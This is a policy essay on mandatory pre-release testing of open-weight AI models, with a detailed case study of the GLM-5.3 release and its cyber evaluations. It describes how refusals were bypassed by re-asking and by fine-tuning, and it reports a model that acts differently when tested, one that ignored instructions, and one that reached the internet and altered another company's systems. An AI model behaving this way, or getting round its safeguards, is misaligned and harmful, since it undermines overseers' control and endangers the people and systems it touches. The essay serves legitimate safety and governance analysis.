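# Mandatory testing of open-weight AI models before release: what a binding rule would have to specify

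## Open weights, capability thresholds and testing before release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to input. Anyone who has them can run, study and alter the model. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish leading models this way, and OpenAI, Google and Meta have published some of theirs. A law that makes developers test such models for dangerous abilities has to require the tests before publication, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

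### What a developer gives up by publishing

The alternative is a closed model, whose weights stay on machines the developer controls. Users reach it only through a service the developer also controls, such as a chat application or an API (a channel through which other programs send the model requests). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, sets out a scale of release options that runs from models no outsider can use, through hosted services and open weights, to fully open source.

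News reports often use "open source" for any model that can be downloaded. Strictly, the term means that the developer also releases the training code and data, under a licence that lets people use and change everything. Hardly any developer does this with a leading model. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, and none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The distinction matters less for a rule about dangerous capabilities, because a person needs the code and data to rebuild a model from scratch but only the weights to use or repurpose it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore treats access to the weights as the main concern for governance. Licence terms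 are a poor substitute for control. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

Someone who can download a model may not have the hardware to run it. The file for Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware cites guidance that running it takes anywhere from eight data-centre chips to 64 or more. A hobbyist with a laptop could not run it, but someone renting machines from a cloud provider could.

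Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's service, which gives the developer most of its control. The developer can log requests, run a second program that detects and blocks harmful ones, and ban accounts. When somebody finds a phrasing that defeats the safeguards (the measures that make a model refuse or fail at harmful tasks), the developer can fix the fault for every user at once. It can also withdraw the model. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that publishing a model's weights permanently ends all of this control.

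The only safeguards that remain after a model's weights are released are those the developer trained into them, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can remove that tendency, and whoever does it can publish the derivative model. Sometimes misuse doesn't require fine-tuning. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the cyber tasks that UK AISI set it, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

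A hosting platform (a site that distributes weights or a cloud service that runs them for customers) can delete its own copy. Bengio and colleagues regard this as a real barrier to many casual misusers, but it doesn't remove copies on private disks or other sites. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version, so a product built on the faulty one may keep the fault.

Many users want open weights for these same reasons. A clinic can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, a safety researcher can study how it works internally, and no supplier can change or discontinue the version a company depends on. Some developers release a model in stages, for example to vetted testers first, then through a hosted service, and finally as public weights. Moonshot used a shortened version of this process for Kimi K3, which it launched on 16 July 2026 with the weights due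 by 27 July. Government testers published their findings on 23 July.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in a dangerous field, such as building cyberattacks or helping to make a biological weapon. Testers try to find the most the model can do, which may be well above what an ordinary user sees. For the Kimi K3 comparison, for example, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body and is part of the standards agency NIST.

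The assessment of K3 relied on automated tests, which are the cheapest form of evaluation and the easiest to repeat. In one, the model received 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and had to turn each into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks in June. The most serious outcome was being able to run any code the model chose on the target. K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated a corporate network of about 20 machines and required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that completes the attack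 could still fail against a well-guarded company.

In expert probing, often called red-teaming, a specialist such as a virologist or a professional penetration tester works with the model for hours or days, pushes further where its answers are good, and judges whether they would help someone who meant harm. This can uncover abilities that no fixed list of questions covers. But the results depend heavily on who the experts are and how much time they get, which makes two such tests hard to compare.

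In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give both groups the same task, and take the difference in their success as the model's contribution. Of the three forms, this comes closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know, which is whether the model enables a novice to do something dangerous that they couldn't do without it. But trials are slow, and the task has to be a harmless stand-in because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon.

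### Thresholds, and what it means to be near one

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which a rule requires safeguards, restriction or refusal of release. The most developed examples come from AI companies' own policies. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber capability. A model is High if it removes an existing bottleneck to cyberattacks at scale, for instance by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also needs them during development.

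Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons differ in the kind of weapon and in who receives the help. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with only a basic technical background to produce known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups to develop novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

None of these thresholds is a number, so somebody has to judge whether a score on 41 browser flaws amounts to "removing a bottleneck". Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk, and the testers may well be unable to tell. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That approach is workable for a closed model, since the developer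 can monitor use and tighten the controls later. The developer of an open-weight model has to resolve the uncertainty before publishing the weights, or accept it.

This is why being near a threshold matters as well as crossing it. Suppose that one scale could express the threshold (T), the measured result (M), the uncertainty in the measurement (U) and the gain that later modification could bring (G). A model is near the threshold when M is below T but M + U + G may reach it.

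Kimi K3's results show how large U can be. Suppose a rule set its threshold at completing "The Last Ones" unaided. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, although it averaged only 17 of the 32 steps. One success in ten is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. An attacker who runs the model privately can keep trying, and if the true rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The attempts are inexpensive, too. UK AISI estimated that a run of this length costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Bengio and colleagues also report that models can increasingly tell a test from real use, so a weak result may understate what the model can do.

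G covers what other people do to the model after release, such as fine-tuning it on attack code or connecting it to better tools. Testers can estimate part of G with a tampering evaluation, in which they alter the model as a hostile user might and then test its capabilities. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025 and reported that the altered versions stayed below its High level.

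A scope trigger determines which models must be tested. One candidate is training compute, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro was trained with about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. It is a natural measure for a model that only matches one already available, but a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk and together add a great deal.

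### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models have so far reached each level of capability first. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by four months on average, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date. This test is lenient, because the open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the statistical resamplings of the data. When Epoch required the open model's own score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, which is about the difference between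 OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on a set of 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The open models it tested through most of 2025 trailed by six to ten months, so the gap is narrowing by this measure. On Epoch's general index, the gap has widened slightly from an average of three months over 2023 to 2025.

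The two estimates are probably biased in opposite directions. Epoch's estimate of four months may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models. UK AISI's estimate may be slightly too long because the institute did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of the open models.

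Other measurements from 2026 vary more. In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives that range for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. The shortest recent figure is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which on 3 December put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These figures come from different tests and do not form a trend. A cautious official would plan for the shortest lag, about three months.

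The lag gives rule-makers advance notice. Testers can examine a dangerous capability in a closed model, while its developer still controls access, and assume that an open model will have something similar within months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would put an open model of that strength between August and November 2026. UK AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open developers will reproduce the jump, so these dates are for planning, not a forecast. Even so, a regulator would have known in April which tests to prepare, and operators of vulnerable systems would have known how long they might have to repair them.

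The notice is less useful in biology, because UK AISI's figure does not cover biology and a general index like Epoch's does not isolate biological capability. Four months' notice is also too short for most legislatures to draft and pass a statute, so it mainly helps an authority that already has the power to demand a test.

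## The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026

On 14 August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks. The company said it needed time to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The release is a useful test case for anyone drafting a testing law, because the dangerous gain came in an update to a model that was already public and the developer was the first to notice it.

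### From announcement to download

During those two weeks, people could use GLM-5.3 only through Z.ai. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* says the model was available through the company's coding products and API, while *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a limited release to trusted partners. These accounts could both be true if the partners got fuller access than ordinary customers. Z.ai also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws.

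Z.ai had already used GLM-5.3 to look for vulnerabilities in real software. Its partners included Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms such as Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). After experts reviewed the results and removed duplicates, Z.ai counted 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. It had disclosed 53 by the day of the announcement and was still notifying the affected projects about others. Security researchers often give a project about 90 days to fix a flaw, so many of these were probably still unfixed when the weights came out and anyone running the model could look for them.

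Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with the weights once somebody downloads them.

Z.ai designed the restriction to be temporary, with two weeks of evaluation with vetted partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the permanent restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by publicly warning about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art.

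Z.ai published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 27 August and the full model on 28 August. The full model's licence lets people use, alter, fine-tune and sell it, with one unusual condition (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). A company must pass a security review before any commercial use if it offers the model to others as a service and if it and its affiliates have together earned more than $10 billion in twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works. The condition therefore applies to the largest cloud providers, which are probably better able than anyone to monitor their customers. A small hosting company or a person running the model privately needs no review, and Flash has an ordinary permissive licence without the condition.

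The full model has about 753 billion parameters and takes up 1,508 gigabytes. Compressed versions appeared on the day of release, and the smallest needs 217 gigabytes but loses a good deal of quality. A less compressed version of 467 gigabytes would just fit on a desktop Mac that costs a little over €10,000. Z.ai's page for the model on the hosting platform Hugging Face later showed 410,074 downloads in a month. That figure indicates how hard a recall would be, although it isn't a count of people who have a working copy.

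### Z.ai's own measurements

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists cyber test scores for the new model, its predecessor GLM-5.2 and several competitors. The table shows scores from three of these tests, with two leading closed models for comparison.

| Test | What the score counts | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Success in finding flaws, 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
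| ExploitBench | Progress towards a working attack on 41 known browser flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Attack tasks solved within six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models at finding flaws but well behind them at turning flaws into attacks, though that was where it had improved most over GLM-5.2. Its CyberGym score rose by seven points while its ExploitGym score more than tripled, so a regulator who looked only at CyberGym might have treated the release as routine. CyberGym scores also give little indication of how much expert labour is still needed. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that the benchmark's creators reported 759 crashes, which yielded nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws after people sorted through them by hand.

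According to the model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". A base model comes from the first and usually largest stage of training, on a vast body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further on particular tasks and rewards good results. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai increased the number and variety of those tasks and used more computing power for them. It writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

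GLM-5.3 came out 59 days after GLM-5.2 and used the same base model. A law that exempted updates to a base model already on the market would not have required GLM-5.3 to be tested. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another group with similar skill and computing power could perhaps have improved the model as much as Z.ai did. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would have missed that potential.

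### What outside testers found

CAISI published the first official assessment on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released up to then and estimated that it was about four months behind the US frontier on a combination of cyber benchmarks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The comparison included some American models that were available only to vetted users. Barry estimated the gap at six to seven months.

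Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (14%). Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April because of its cyber skills. If the attempts are independent, chance alone could easily produce a gap that small. On an internal Anthropic test, in which the model had to take full control of a program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero. GLM-5.2 also scored zero.

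GLM-5.3 came four months after Mythos Preview, a gap consistent with CAISI's estimate. On these two tests, an open model of that strength arrived at the start of the window that UK AISI's figures had implied.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model directly. In one session, GLM-5.3 spent about a day finding previously unknown flaws in a browser and combining them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. In another, Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in API charges. These sessions are closer to real use than a benchmark is, but they are single demonstrations guided by specialists and don't show how often a less skilled person would succeed.

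GLM-5.3 refused a plainly malicious request, but its safeguards failed in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, depending on the technique. People could remove the safeguards cheaply, and several developers published altered copies within days of the launch. Kumari reports that on two of three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate of Anthropic's own altered copy fell from above 90% to around 3% and 2%, while its general scientific ability stayed about the same.

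Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, also ran ExploitBench and published its results on 30 October. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute then changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test, including whether the model received its own earlier reasoning back. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 under the same settings and 5.22 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack on eight flaws, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none.

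An official who stopped after the first run would have cleared the model as weaker than its predecessor. The institute could not determine which of the three changes made the difference, and it warned that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions doesn't prove the model lacks it. Almost any regulator could afford to repeat the corrected test, since all 41 tasks cost about $679 in model charges and took 74 hours of running time.

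The corrected result supports Z.ai's own figure, which is 8.70 points on the same scale. CAISI got about 9.8 by counting the best of three attempts at each flaw, whereas the Japanese institute made only one attempt. Z.ai combined results from three runs, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but none of them suggests that the company exaggerated.

These ExploitBench scores have two weaknesses. The test runs the browser's JavaScript engine without the protections that surround it in a real browser. The flaws are also public, so the model may have seen solutions to them during training. The security firm Irregular found reason to take the second weakness seriously when GLM-5.3, in separate tests, repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.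 Irregular also put the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical assessment.

### The dispute over what the release changed

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the conclusion that open weights are dangerous. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic sells closed models, is considering a stock-market listing and has been calling for regulation. In its post, Anthropic argues that governments should independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors. Its interest matters little for the capability results, because CAISI's findings broadly match them and the Japanese institute measured a similar jump over GLM-5.2.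 The exact failure rates for the safeguards come only from Anthropic, although Irregular's record of no refusals is consistent with them.

In Anthropic's comparison with its own models, Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks on GLM-5.3's safeguards did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. But the technique that worked every time on GLM-5.3 requires access to a model's weights, and nobody outside Anthropic has Claude's. The contrast is therefore mainly evidence about the effect of releasing weights, rather than about how well the two companies trained their models to refuse.

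Cornelißen doubts that the release helped attackers much. He argues that anyone who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. This argument is strong, but less so for attackers whom the commercial service would have refused or banned, and he grants that no provider can block a model that people host themselves. Attackers can also steal machine time instead of renting it, which lowers the hardware barrier. Japan's institute cites reports of attackers running open-weight models on hijacked cloud systems. Those reports concern open-weight models in general, so they are not evidence that GLM-5.3 has been misused. The assessments by Anthropic, Irregular and the Japanese institute describe controlled tests, not attacks on real victims.

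The absence of a provider also helps defenders. In the week of the release, a commercial model refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in their own software. A security team that runs GLM-5.3 itself avoids that problem. Z.ai argued at the launch that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them. Anthropic accepts that defenders gain, and its researchers reported the browser flaws they had found with GLM-5.3 to the maintainer. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview, had produced more than 10,000 vulnerability findings, which suggests that defenders can benefit from a capable model without public weights if they are selected for access.

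The disagreement is largely about timing. If projects can repair flaws faster than attackers find them, wide access favours defence, and a delay of a few months mostly protects those who are slow to repair. Z.ai's figures from the day of the announcement show that 53 of 2,436 flaws had been disclosed, which suggests that repair was slower than discovery. But the disclosure effort had only just begun, and the figures don't show how many projects had quietly fixed their software. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings.

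### Known on 28 August, and learned later

When the weights came out, the public evidence on GLM-5.3's cyber abilities came from Z.ai: the benchmark scores, the count of flaws in real software and the company's admission that the gain had surprised it. Early independent results covered programming. GLM-5.3 ranked second behind Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

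CAISI's official *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found that GLM-5.3's predecessor matched Opus 4.6 in cyber capabilities and had mixed results on safeguards and security. That assessment and Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 had more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores for building attacks gave an authority enough reason to demand a test before 28 August.

The official confirmation came 20 days after publication, Anthropic's failure rates for the safeguards came after 32 days, and the Japanese results came after nine weeks. On 2 October, when GLM-5.3 had been public for five weeks, the Japanese institute still reported, based on GLM-5.2, that advanced attack-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

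Some of this testing could have been done sooner. Outside testers can measure a model's capabilities through an API, and Z.ai was running one from 14 August. The Japanese institute's 74 hours of testing would have fitted into the two-week delay, though perhaps without enough time to discover that the first run was faulty. Testing an altered copy required the weights, so outsiders could have done it before publication only if Z.ai had given them the weights early.

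Z.ai later co-wrote a safety framework, but in August it decided for itself when the model was ready. Cornelißen observes that outsiders cannot tell what the two-week delay achieved. Anthropic tested the safeguards only afterwards, so its results do not show whether Z.ai's extra work strengthened them. Even the least effective of Anthropic's techniques worked on the released version 64% of the time.

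## The case for and against making the tests mandatory

Z.ai alone decided that GLM-5.3 was ready to publish. A mandatory testing law would take at least part of that decision away from developers. A modest version would require them to run the tests and hand over the results, while a stronger one would also let an authority delay or block a release. Opponents mostly object to the power to block, and several of their arguments are much weaker against a duty to test.

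Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, in a statement the company published in late July 2026. He was responding to reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei opposes such a ban because the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants the tests to cover cyber and biological dangers and alignment problems, meaning signs that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. He thinks the results should settle whether open models are riskier than closed ones.

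### Testing while the developer still has control

Amodei's main argument for testing open models before release is that nobody can withdraw published weights, that some future model may let people do serious harm they could not otherwise do, and that tests can identify at least some of those models in advance. He concludes that the law should require the tests before publication, when a bad result can still affect the release.

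Bengio and colleagues accept most of this. They write that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including the risk that others remove the safeguards, but they do not recommend particular laws. Z.ai, an open-weight developer, and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI also accept that an open release is irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later (Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

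Critics reply that the tests would be pointless because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, so a criminal won't use the version that passed. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, answers that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, for instance by fine-tuning, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. But the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who does this. A better answer is to require a tampering evaluation.

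MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also reports a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The demonstration shows that the refusals were gone, but not whether the instructions would have worked, which a capability evaluation has to find out.

MacCarthy's own argument is about consistency. The US government reviews leading closed models under a nominally voluntary programme that apparently excludes open-weight models. But publishing a model's weights does not reduce the risks of ordinary use. During cybersecurity testing, a faulty set-up let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to test that version less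 strictly because its weights will be public. The argument is sound, but it supports testing open-weight models only if the government should be reviewing closed ones.

Testing before release could also give defenders some weeks' warning of what a model can do, so that they can repair the systems most at risk before the public gets it. A law would make that warning dependable. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes the lag between closed and open models as a window of this kind, but adds that it helps only those given early access. Anthropic gave companies such as Amazon and Apple early access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for it.

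Closed models are ahead of open ones, which already gives defenders much of this warning. Defenders would also learn from a test of the open model which specific abilities are about to become public, and when. But warning is useful only where defenders can act on it quickly. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building a defence would take years. If he is right, a few weeks' notice would achieve little against biological threats, and only refusing or restricting the release would help.

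### Who bears the harm, and who tests voluntarily

The economic case for regulation is that developers gain users and reputation from a release while other people bear much of the possible harm. A hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack, for example, had no part in the decision to publish the model used in the attack. Bengio and colleagues write that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create. Developers left to themselves will therefore probably spend too little on testing.

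The benefits of open-weight models also go largely to people other than the developer. Amodei himself calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A developer who gives a model away cannot charge for most of its value, so an expensive testing duty might leave the world with too few open models. The argument therefore supports only tests that cost little relative to the possible harm, and only for models that could cause a great deal of harm.

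Liability, the usual alternative to testing in advance, works poorly for open-weight models. It gives developers a reason to prevent damage they expect to pay for, but Bengio and colleagues note that it is unclear who should answer for harm done with a model that someone else has altered, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Supporters of a mandate also argue that voluntary testing is too rare. Some developers test thoroughly, but adequate testing of open-weight models is still the exception, and competition discourages caution. CEPS observes that one company's restraint works only until someone else builds the same thing.

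Opponents of a mandate can argue that norms are improving without a law. Tse and colleagues say that developers should fine-tune a model adversarially before release to find its worst-case capabilities, and should suspend any release that crosses a red line. They also argue that open models should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because more people can modify them and nobody can monitor the results. Z.ai co-wrote this framework, so a legislator could adopt much of it without importing the views of a closed competitor. But the framework is voluntary, and Z.ai would still judge its own models under it.

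### The marginal-risk argument

The most influential objection comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Its 25 authors are mostly academics, with some from organisations such as Hugging Face, Meta and GitHub. As an argument against restricting releases, it runs as follows:

1. Restricting a release can prevent only its marginal risk, measured against closed models, search engines and other tools.
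2. For most kinds of misuse, nobody has shown that open models add much.
3. There is therefore not yet a good reason to restrict them.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing a given kind of misuse. An analyst has to identify the threat and who would carry it out, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily new defences could offset the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger.

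They also worked through two examples. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They found considerable added risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent. People could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person without the restrictions that closed services impose, and there were already real victims. By January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness.

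The finding on software flaws is out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. They also knew of no attackers who had successfully used open models to automate the search for flaws. The controlled tests of GLM-5.3 make both assumptions much less reliable, though they don't prove that criminals have since automated the search with open models.

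The argument is also weaker against testing than against refusing a release, because an authority cannot estimate how much risk a release adds without testing the model. Kapoor and colleagues call for more evidence of this kind. They acknowledge that their framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, since it does not weigh benefits against risks or account for unforeseen dangers.

If a closed model already has the same capability, the baseline should be what a hostile user can actually get out of that model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the safeguards on a closed service work. Where the safeguards do work, an open model of equal capability adds a good deal of risk.

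The argument is at its weakest when releases come in a series. Suppose an authority clears any model that raises the risk by no more than 10% over the models already available. If R₀ is the initial risk and every release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is R₀ × 1.1ⁿ. With a release every two months, the risk is 1.8 times the original after one year and 5.6 times after three, even though the authority followed its rule every time. The 10% is invented, but Bengio et al. and Tse et al. both warn that acceptable increases can compound this way.

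Recent scores show how a moving baseline can make a gain look smaller. On the 41 browser flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 30 points more than its predecessor but only 22 points more than Kimi K3, which had come out in between. Another release in August could have reduced the apparent gain further without any change to GLM-5.3. These capability scores come from different testers, and risk need not rise in proportion to them.

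Someone who favors judging each model by its marginal risk can reply that refusing the latest model does not undo earlier releases, so a refusal can prevent only the risk that model adds. That is correct for an official deciding one case, but a legislator is setting the rule for the whole series of releases, including models that nobody has trained yet.

Measuring every model against a fixed date would reveal the cumulative increase, but a rule based only on that measure would eventually block models that add nothing to what anyone can already download. An authority therefore also needs to know how much each model adds to what is already available. It can use that increment to judge what a refusal would achieve today, and the total to judge whether the allowance for future models is still acceptable. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative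 trends call for a different threshold.

### Evidence that models help people do harm

"Uplift" is the improvement a model makes in a person's ability to do a harmful task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe their study as the largest public randomised trial of its kind on uplift in laboratory work. The trial is some of the best evidence against assuming that a model with high benchmark scores makes novices dangerous.

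The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without written procedures, on tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

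The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference on this measure.

That doesn't show that they made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to a rise to more than two and a half times the rate. So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect an effect. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

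The partial results lean towards a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the fact because completion rates were very low, and it is therefore suggestive at best.

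The trial does not show what effect later models would have. The 2025 models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A model that made fewer of these errors might change the result considerably. The trial also did not include trained biologists, teams or models fine-tuned for the work.

The trial gives legislators a reason not to refuse a release because of a biology benchmark alone. It also shows the limits of waiting for better evidence, since Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, whereas GLM-5.3 came out 59 days after GLM-5.2. An authority could use trials to check whether its quicker tests predict anything, but it could not run one for every release.

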